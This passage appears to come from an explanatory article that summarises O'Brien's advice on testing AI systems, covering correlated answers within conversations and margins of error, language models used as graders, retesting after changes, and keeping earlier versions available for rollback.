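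O'Brien also warns that testers can overestimate the precision of their results. The usual statistics for pass-or-fail answers assume that trials are independent and equivalent, but answers in the same conversation may not be independent because earlier questions can affect later answers. Suppose a system answers 160 of 200 questions correctly. If the answers are independent, the 95% margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points. But if testers asked the questions in 20 conversations of ten, and the answers in each conversation were either all right or all wrong, they would have only 20 independent results and a margin of about 17.5 points. Starting a new conversation for each question avoids this problem, though testers also need some long conversations if people will use the system that way.

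Using another language model to grade the answers adds a second source of error. O'Brien considers this acceptable for simple questions with one right answer, but prefers a panel of human experts for summaries and reasoning. Testers who use a model as the grader would have to keep the same version of it too, or a change in the grader could look like a change in the team.

Designing such a test takes a lot of work, but O'Brien points out that testers can reuse it each time the system changes. The manual requires programme managers to decide in advance what will trigger new tests after a system enters service. Testers must also support ways to return to an earlier version if a new one causes problems, which is possible only if someone has kept the earlier version and knows how well it worked.
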